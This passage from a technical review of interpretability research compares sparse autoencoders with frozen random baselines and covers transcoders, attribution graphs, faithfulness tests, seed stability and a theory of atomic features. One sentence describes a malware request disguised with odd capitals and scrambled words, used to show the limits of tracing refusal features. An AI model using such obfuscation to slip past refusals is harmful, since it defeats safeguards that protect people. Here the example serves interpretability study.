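- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far. The encoder trains normally.
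- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what a feature responds to stay random. Training can change the feature's threshold and its direction.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features, averaged over three runs:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe accuracy with one feature | Causal editing |
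|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with detection scoring, using 50 passages on which each feature fired and 50 random ones. The judging model was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one (87% in the paper's abstract). The frozen-encoder SAE did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 70%.

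The abstract reports that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across all the models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

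The baselines also test different claims. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train the encoder freely, so it isn't surprising that their features can have recognisable firing patterns. Their scores show that a clear description is no evidence that a feature's *direction* plays any role in the model's computation. The frozen encoder is the better control for specificity, and the trained SAE scored clearly higher than it on interpretability.

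### What the causal editing score measures

The causal editing test is RAVEL, the Paris and Tokyo test described earlier. Its score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5.

In Llama-3-8B and in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on causal editing, including the fully trained ones. The baselines match the trained SAEs there mainly because none of them edits the model successfully. One of the paper's failed runs, a frozen-decoder SAE for Llama-3-8B, scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probe accuracy was exactly at chance.

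The results for layer 12 of Gemma are more informative. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, the soft-frozen decoder 0.23, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder only 0.05. The soft-frozen result is the serious challenge because it is about as high as the trained SAE's.

RAVEL also isn't the independent check that Bricken and colleagues had in mind. They labeled a feature based on its firings before looking at the effect of that one feature. In RAVEL, an automated search chooses which features to copy based on how well copying them changes the model's answers, so a dictionary only needs to contain some combination of features that produces the right change. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test whether single features from their frozen dictionaries have effects that match their labels.

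### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions are too close to random to represent the model's features. They calculate that the probability of a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given target is at most exp(−2304 × 0.8²/2), or about 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 tries, the chance that any soft-frozen direction can point exactly at the target is less than 10⁻³¹⁵.

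The bound is correct, but it concerns *exact* alignment, and a direction can be useful without that. Let **r** be a feature's random start and **t** the target direction, each of length one. In a space this large they are nearly perpendicular. Training can then move the feature to

**v** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**t**

This vector has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with the target is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If training starts from the closest of the 73,728 random directions, it can reach a cosine of about 0.67 with the target.

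A feature with this direction can reproduce much of the target's effect. If it fires at strength 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, it contributes the full amount along **t**. It also adds an unwanted component of length 1.33 along **r**. However, later layers may respond little to a random direction, and other features can cancel part of this component. The soft-frozen dictionary is therefore better described as a very noisy learned dictionary than as a random one.

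Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The table adds the largest cosine that a feature could reach with a target perpendicular to its starting direction. The last row is for a frozen decoder whose directions come from the same random distribution as the soft-frozen ones, so its scores differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Minimum cosine with start | Largest cosine with target | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | Causal editing |
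|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The causal editing score falls only slightly as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but when the directions can't move at all, it loses two thirds of the 0.18 by which the 0.95 dictionary exceeds a do-nothing edit. Korznikov and colleagues take the slight fall as further evidence that the score doesn't depend on learned directions. The better interpretation is that a small learned component in each direction is enough to edit the model. The score can therefore show whether a dictionary has learned anything about useful directions, but not whether it has learned them accurately.

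This is still a problem for anyone who uses the score to show that features are the model's own. In the discussion of Apollo Research's post, one person suggests that steering with a feature or removing it is enough to tell whether the model uses it. Another asks how that would distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is only close to one. The soft-frozen experiment suggests that causal editing often can't distinguish the two.

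The soft-frozen baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction from small adjustments to random directions. However, they measured the directions only during the first 10% of training. This shows that good reconstruction can come before feature learning, but not that the features stay near their random starting directions.

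### Controls for a new claim

The 2023 answer still holds after the control experiments, but in a narrower form. If a single feature is labelled only from its firings, and ablating it then has the predicted effect, the later layers do respond to something in that feature's direction. Experiments with random networks and frozen dictionaries have not produced a counterexample. But a feature can pass this test even if it is a noisy version of something the model uses, or a mixture of several things the model uses.

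Stricter causal tests can distinguish trained dictionaries from frozen ones, as the name-completion experiments of Makelov, Lange and Nanda did. Each edit changed only a couple of features, so a frozen dictionary was much less likely to succeed through a lucky combination.

The right control for a new result depends on the claim:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The feature reflects something the network learned | Train an SAE on the same network with random weights, and compare features that fire on many different tokens |
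| The SAE learned when the concept is present | Train an SAE with a frozen encoder |
| The feature's direction matters to the model | Make the same edits with a frozen and a soft-frozen decoder |
| A selected group of features controls a behaviour | Run the same search on a frozen dictionary, and report the score of an edit that does nothing |
| A new SAE design recovers features better | Test it on synthetic data with known features that vary in frequency |

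Korznikov and colleagues recommend giving the baselines the same data and training settings as the new SAE, repeating the runs with different random seeds, and reporting the gap for each measure separately. The repeats matter because many of the gaps are small. Chanin ran the same benchmarks five times on one unchanged SAE and calculated how much two single runs must differ for the difference to be unlikely to be noise. The threshold was 0.035 for probe accuracy with one feature, slightly more than the difference between 0.69 and 0.72, and 0.075 for the part of RAVEL that measures whether the intended answer changes.

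## Whether features can stand in for the network's own layers

These controls test the features in a dictionary, but a dictionary can also fail by leaving things out. Suppose a layer does ten things and a dictionary has perfect features for six of them. All six would pass the specificity and causal effect tests, and neither test would reveal the other four. To find those, researchers have to add up all the features and examine what is missing.

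### Measuring what a reconstruction leaves out

Explained variance compares the squared reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. Each dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but this percentage doesn't measure how much the unexplained part affects the model's output.

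A more direct test replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Unlike the error-preserving edits used on single features, this test deliberately discards the reconstruction error. Researchers report either the increase in prediction loss or the KL divergence between the original and new output probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

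The choice of baseline can make the result look better than it is. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.5 with the reconstruction, and 12.0 with the activation set to zero. The reconstruction recovers (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss. But an increase of 0.5 means the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 40%, and a much weaker model might do as well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* makes this objection and recommends reporting how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss.

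### What the error contains

The reconstruction error has structure, so losing it matters more than losing random noise would. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. This can happen when a dictionary has no feature for some direction, because whatever lies along that direction ends up in the error. It can also happen because the sparsity penalty makes features fire too weakly, as with the red feature that fired at 0.7 on an activation of 0.8, which leaves a faint copy of the feature in the error.

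A larger dictionary could fill some of these gaps, but Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs reconstruct mostly the same contexts poorly. The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error both contribute to the model's increase in loss, so both affect its predictions.

The blog post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* examined a circuit in Gemma-2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Ablating the SAE errors in the residual stream destroyed the model's performance. This suggests that the errors carry something the circuit needs, though removing them also gives later layers activations unlike any they normally receive.

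### Transcoders

Even a perfect SAE would only describe the activation at one place in the model. It would not show how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder is meant to do this for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input h and tries to produce the layer's output y from a few active features:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

These are an SAE's equations, except that the target is y instead of h. Here z is the feature strengths, W and b are the learned weights and offsets, and f is ReLU or a similar function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness to the model's outputs.

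The main advantage of transcoders is that they make it easier to connect features in different layers. An MLP mixes its inputs through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so it is hard to tell how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the only nonlinearity is each feature's rule for firing.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *cross-layer* transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in these transcoders reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with its transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers.

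The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The team left out easy prompts, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Small errors also add up, because each layer of the replacement model works on activations that earlier replacements have distorted.

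### Building an attribution graph

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors for one prompt at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same procedure with ordinary transcoders, one per layer:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record each MLP's output, where each attention head attends, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations.
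2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's as a fixed error term.
3. Hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values. Each feature's input is now a linear function of the features before it.
4. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later feature and on the output scores. This is the earlier feature's strength times the weight of its connection to the later one.
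5. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output, then label and group the rest.

The result is an *attribution graph*. If a feature receives 1.0 from one earlier feature, −0.6 from another and 0.4 from an error term, its total input is 0.8.

After step 2, the *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original model, but only on this prompt. Suppose a layer computes x² and its transcoder computes 2x. At x = 3, the layer gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 3.

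| Input | Original layer | Transcoder plus fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 11 |

The exact match at x = 3 is no evidence that the transcoder approximates the layer well. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match, because its error term would be 9.

A more useful measure is how much of the graph consists of error terms. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to important features that doesn't come from errors. Their replacement score is stricter because it counts only the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt. If errors contribute 20% of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence is traceable from end to end. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph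 from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

An error term has no inputs in the graph, so tracing stops there. One prompt asked for malware but disguised the request with odd capitals and scrambled words, and almost everything active on the disguised words was error. The team could see features for refusal later in the prompt but couldn't find out what had triggered them.

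Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because the graph doesn't explain how the model computed them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where the model attended.

### Testing a graph by editing the original model

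In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", the article that "accountant" requires. In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active and feed features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an" when it was correct, but had little effect on its choice of "a", the more common article.

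The researchers also froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The edits then had much weaker effects, so most of the planning features' influence passes through other features, as expected from the graph.

Tests of this indirect influence are more informative than tests of direct connections. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an edit will almost always confirm a direct connection, because with attention fixed, the connection's strength is how much one feature's direction adds to another's input. But the second feature may not go on to activate a third. Their tests of such indirect effects were generally consistent with the graphs but coarse. They usually edited groups of features, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values to change the output.

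### Imitating a layer by different means

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs using steps the layer doesn't take, just as two programs can sort any list correctly with different algorithms. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this in a case simple enough to check by hand, though it describes its results as very preliminary.

The layer to be imitated takes a list of numbers, most of them zero, and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough, since

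|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When Olah trained a sparse transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with each equal to p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra "datapoint feature" that fires on p and outputs p:

contribution to the output = p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

The numbers λ and b are learned. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature behaves as follows on the first three numbers:

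| Input | Correct output | Strength of datapoint feature | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

The sparsity penalty favours this solution because p now activates one feature instead of three. The ordinary features for the first three numbers change so that they no longer fire on p. In Olah's experiments, datapoint features became more prominent as the product of the repetition rate and the sparsity penalty increased.

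The datapoint feature would pass both common tests, specificity and causal effect. It is specific because it fires on p and very little else. It has a causal effect because subtracting its contribution from the original layer's output on p leaves only zeros, so the layer passes nothing on. Yet the original layer has no unit for p and treats each number separately.

The last row of the table reveals the mismatch. Lowering the first input by 0.1 changes one output of the original layer but all three outputs of the datapoint feature. The table of all such sensitivities is called the *Jacobian*, a matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input. On p, for the first three numbers, the original and the transcoder have these Jacobians:

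| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 (transcoder: 1) | 0 (transcoder: 1) | 0 (transcoder: 1) |
| Output 2 | 0 (transcoder: 1) | 1 (transcoder: 1) | 0 (transcoder: 1) |
| Output 3 | 0 (transcoder: 1) | 0 (transcoder: 1) | 1 (transcoder: 1) |

The two Jacobians have a cosine similarity of 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, even though the outputs on p are identical. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians, the datapoint feature disappeared, but some of the ordinary features were still slightly wrong.

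The toy model doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Real training text contains repeated passages, but language models memorise some of them too, so a feature for a memorised passage would be faithful. Olah notes that a transcoder can't diverge very far from the original, because it has to match it after every layer.

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model of true/false logic that they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. To see why sparsity encourages this, suppose layer 1 computes c = "a and b", and layer 2 computes "c and d". A faithful transcoder has one feature for each step, and both fire when a, b and d are all true.

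A cross-layer transcoder can instead have one layer-1 feature for "a, b and d", which writes to both layers' outputs, and another for "a and b but not d", which writes only to layer 1's output. The transcoder still reproduces both outputs exactly, with at most one feature active at a time, but its final output no longer depends on c. If a researcher sets c to true when only d is true, the original model outputs "true" and the replacement outputs "false".

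Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in the 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but hides an exchange in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here if the original model works that way.

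### How well the two models agree under edits

Since the local replacement model matches the original exactly on its prompt, any difference after an edit comes from how the two models respond to it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in both, subtracted the unedited activations, and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the edit, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the difference in direction between the changes, since at a cosine of 0.8 even the best rescaling would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

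Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones. The team suspects that the fixed rescaling factors cause much of the size mismatch. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities.

The graph was more accurate for individual connections. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the first feature was 0.72. An attribution graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about nearby steps, but a long chain of steps needs to be tested separately.

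### Comparing transcoders with the layer's own neurons

Researchers adopted learned features because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. A layer with most of its neurons switched off may therefore be able to stand in for the full layer.

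Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in these models can be positive or negative, so they treated each neuron as two features, one per sign. For each token, they kept only the most active features, typically around 50, and set the rest to zero.

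Pruning alone worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layers had a larger squared error than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction to each pruned layer's output. The squared error was still higher than the transcoders', but the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell below theirs. The same happened in other models. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

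The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to reproduce a layer's output. Transcoders might also improve with the same training.

Their other main finding doesn't depend on the correction. Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 with those of the same neuron. These are the results for one set of Gemma 3 transcoders, two thirds of the way through each model:

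| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature firings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are much rarer in early layers. They also fire only about a third as often as the neurons they match, so they may pick out the more interpretable part of a neuron's activity.

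Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian to check which features compute in the same way as the layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. The features that copy neurons scored about 0.3 on their own, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Olah expects superposition to blur a real layer's Jacobian, so even a good transcoder shouldn't match it perfectly. But this doesn't obviously explain why nearly all of the agreement comes from the neuron features.

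Training seems to shape the other features less. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, compared with about zero for neuron features. The soft-frozen dictionaries likewise stayed close to random directions, and they performed well. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most features that ever fired had moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched a neuron.

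There is also causal evidence for neuron features. Earlier work traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching neuron features in published transcoders. Ablating these features' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other features that wrote to the same part of the output had strong effects.

Transcoders still have features that neurons lack. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the feature that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that activated it most. The transcoder's feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while neurons almost never did. In an example about the word "red", transcoder features combined a few polysemantic neurons into something that responded only to red.

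Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these concepts. A common phrase recurs in the training text, so training can lead a transcoder to give it a feature even if the layer handles the words separately, as happened with p in Olah's transcoder. Their faithfulness test covers only small changes to a layer's input, and they have not yet compared how the features respond to larger edits.

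## Whether there is one right set of units

Transcoder features and neurons are different units that can each account for the same layer. Two dictionaries can also account for a layer with different units, even if every feature in both passes the specificity and causal effect tests.

Suppose a layer represents the language and tone of a text along four perpendicular directions of length one: **f** for French, **g** for German, **m** for formal and **n** for informal. Two dictionaries, each with four features, rebuild every activation exactly:

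| Text | Activation | Features active in dictionary A | Feature active in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal French | **f** + **m** | "French" and "formal" | "Formal French" |
| Informal French | **f** + **n** | "French" and "informal" | "Informal French" |
| Formal German | **g** + **m** | "German" and "formal" | "Formal German" |
| Informal German | **g** + **n** | "German" and "informal" | "Informal German" |

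A researcher can't distinguish the two dictionaries by specificity, because every feature in both fires only on texts that fit its label. Edits can't distinguish them either. To turn formal French into formal German with dictionary A, the researcher replaces "French" with "German", which adds **g** − **f**. With dictionary B, the researcher replaces "formal French" with "formal German", which adds (**g** + **m**) − (**f** + **m**), and this also equals **g** − **f**.

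The training loss differs between the two dictionaries, but for reasons unrelated to the model's computation. The sparsity penalty for each text is 2λ in dictionary A and √2 λ, about 1.41λ, in dictionary B, so training favours B. With ten languages and ten tones, however, A needs 20 features and B needs 100. A dictionary with 50 features can't have one for every combination, so the researcher's choice of size can determine which units appear.

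Whether both sets can be parts of the computation depends on what the later layers do. If one later neuron responds to French in any tone and another to formality in any language, "formal French" isn't a step in the computation, just as "yellow" wasn't in the colour example. But a model could also have one neuron for French and another only for formal French. Both features would then be real parts of the computation, but neither dictionary would have the full set, so features can be real even if there isn't one right dictionary.

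### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

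Only 30% of the features were shared in a dictionary of 131,072 features for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a dictionary of 32,768 features for Pythia 160M. The rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, mostly had partners that pointed in quite different directions. Letting several features have the same partner made almost no difference.

Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell with each extra training run, but a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that falls to zero.

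Many orphans have clear descriptions. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a detection test. The feature it was paired with, at a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words. Shared features scored higher on average, but a single training run still misses many interpretable features.

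Agreement fell when the dictionary was larger or allowed more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the standard penalty, found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). The low figures could therefore result from the training method, and a best dictionary might exist that training rarely finds. But if many different dictionaries have almost the same loss, even a better optimiser would give little reason to prefer one of them.

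SAEs may also disagree when what the model represents has no natural divisions. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. An SAE could cover the circle with 12 evenly spaced features, but shifting them all by half an hour would work just as well. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds might divide such nonlinear structures differently.

A shared seed can also make features look more stable than they are. GemmaScope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed. An earlier study matched GemmaScope features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

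### Feature splitting

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues saw one "San Francisco" feature become two and then eleven as the dictionaries grew, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

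Splitting a feature can reveal real differences. In the smallest dictionary for the one-layer model, a feature that fires on "the" in mathematical prose promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-feature dictionary has one version of this feature for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The model's predictions differ between these contexts, and the coarse feature averages over the differences.

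Bricken and colleagues found that features can merge as well as split as the dictionary grows, so the pattern is more complicated than a tree. If features only split, we could treat small and large dictionaries as describing the same thing at different levels of detail. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be as large as necessary. Smaller dictionaries would then give a less specific summary of that set.

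In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning the basic pieces that any good decomposition has to arrive at. According to Paulo and Belrose's description of the result, SAE features aren't atomic because a "meta SAE" can decompose them further. In the example above, the direction of "formal French" is **f** + **m**, which a second SAE could split into "French" and "formal". A larger dictionary may therefore contain more compounds rather than more basic pieces.

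This is a good argument against treating the features of the largest available dictionary as the model's basic units. But a compound feature may still be real even if its direction can be split, because the model may use it as a unit. For example, a later neuron may respond only to formal French.

### Agreement between separate models

Bricken and colleagues found similar features in the dictionaries for their two one-layer models, which would be unlikely if features were accidents of SAE training. Over about 41 million tokens, the Arabic-script feature in one model had a correlation of 0.91 with its closest counterpart in the other. This was a favourable example, since the median correlation across all features in the dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

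The features' effects seemed much less similar. For the two Arabic features, the correlation between their direct effects on all tokens was only 0.23. Two features that fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, were a more extreme case. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their direct effects were negatively correlated.

This disagreement may be mostly noise. Both "pone" features strongly promote the full stop that comes next in a citation. They differ only in small effects on tokens the model would almost never predict there. Bricken and colleagues therefore also compared each feature's activity multiplied by its effect on the token that actually came next. Pairs of features that fired on the same text mostly agreed on this measure too.

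Other studies compare models that differ in more than their random seed. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* (2024) pairs features from different large language models by when they fire, and finds that the paired features have similar spatial relations within each model. *Towards Universality* reports that most features are similar in a transformer and in Mamba, a language model design that doesn't rely on attention. The blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that features from separately trained models match only after a rotation, so a researcher has to rotate a steering vector from one model before using it in another. The models could still share features, because a rotation changes the coordinates of directions but keeps the angles between them.

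A feature found in several models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but the shared pattern may still come from the text. Even networks with random weights yield features for single words, so two such networks would probably share many of them.

### A theory of atomic features

The most developed case for a single set comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every activation by adding up a few directions from one fixed list:

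f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the activation for text x, the columns of A are the M directions, and z(x) gives their strengths, of which at most K are above zero. They also assume the directions are spread out enough that the strengths can be recovered from the activation. They call the entries on this list atomic features.

Their first theorem shows that this list is the only efficient one. Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs at least K active features, and one with fewer than M features sometimes needs at least 2K.

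Dictionary B describes each text with one feature where A needs two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which also assumes that the strengths vary freely. In the example they don't, because formal French always gives **f** + **m**. If one text gave 2**f** + **m** and another **f** + 2**m**, they would lie in different directions, and no single "formal French" feature could rebuild both, though "French" and "formal" together still could.

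Peng and colleagues give a similar example with words. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. The words "tree" and "sidewalk" cover both cases more simply.

The theorem also requires every combination of K features to occur. This is a strong assumption, because concepts such as "formal" and "informal" usually exclude each other. Finally, the theorem requires an exact description, but real SAEs leave a reconstruction error and are probably much smaller than the list of features they are meant to recover.

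A second result, the recovery principle, deals with dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A good enough dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If the shares fall with the square of an atom's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m, so a dictionary 16 times as large is guaranteed only about four times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this.

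The theory leads to three predictions:

- Many features in a small dictionary have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts share features for whatever is common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries contain both general features and the specific features that fall under them.

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When the researchers matched features by when they fire, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

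To test the second prediction, they trained 16,384-feature dictionaries on five collections of text, some with Wikipedia-based datasets and some without. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across collections. As a control, they compared principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Almost none of the components matched in most comparisons, and no more than 15% matched in any. Similarity between the collections therefore can't fully explain why the features match.

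The third prediction is the most surprising, because splitting seems to destroy general features. With 512 features, a single feature covers words that begin with "a". With 2,048, it starts to miss words that have their own, more specific features:

| Feature | Fires on "ah-" words | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a-", 512-feature dictionary | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
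| "a-", 2,048-feature dictionary | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| "ab-", 2,048-feature dictionary | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| "ap-", 2,048-feature dictionary | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| "as-", 2,048-feature dictionary | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In much larger dictionaries, the general "a-" feature became accurate again. Across three sets of hierarchical labels (word beginnings, cities and biological species), both general and specific features were most accurate in the two largest dictionaries. The 131,072-feature dictionary for one of the models also contained chains of increasingly specific features, such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane".

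The larger dictionaries were also allowed more active features, up to 128 compared with 32 for the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active features, the general feature no longer disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features. If so, it is weaker evidence against a single set of features than it first appeared.

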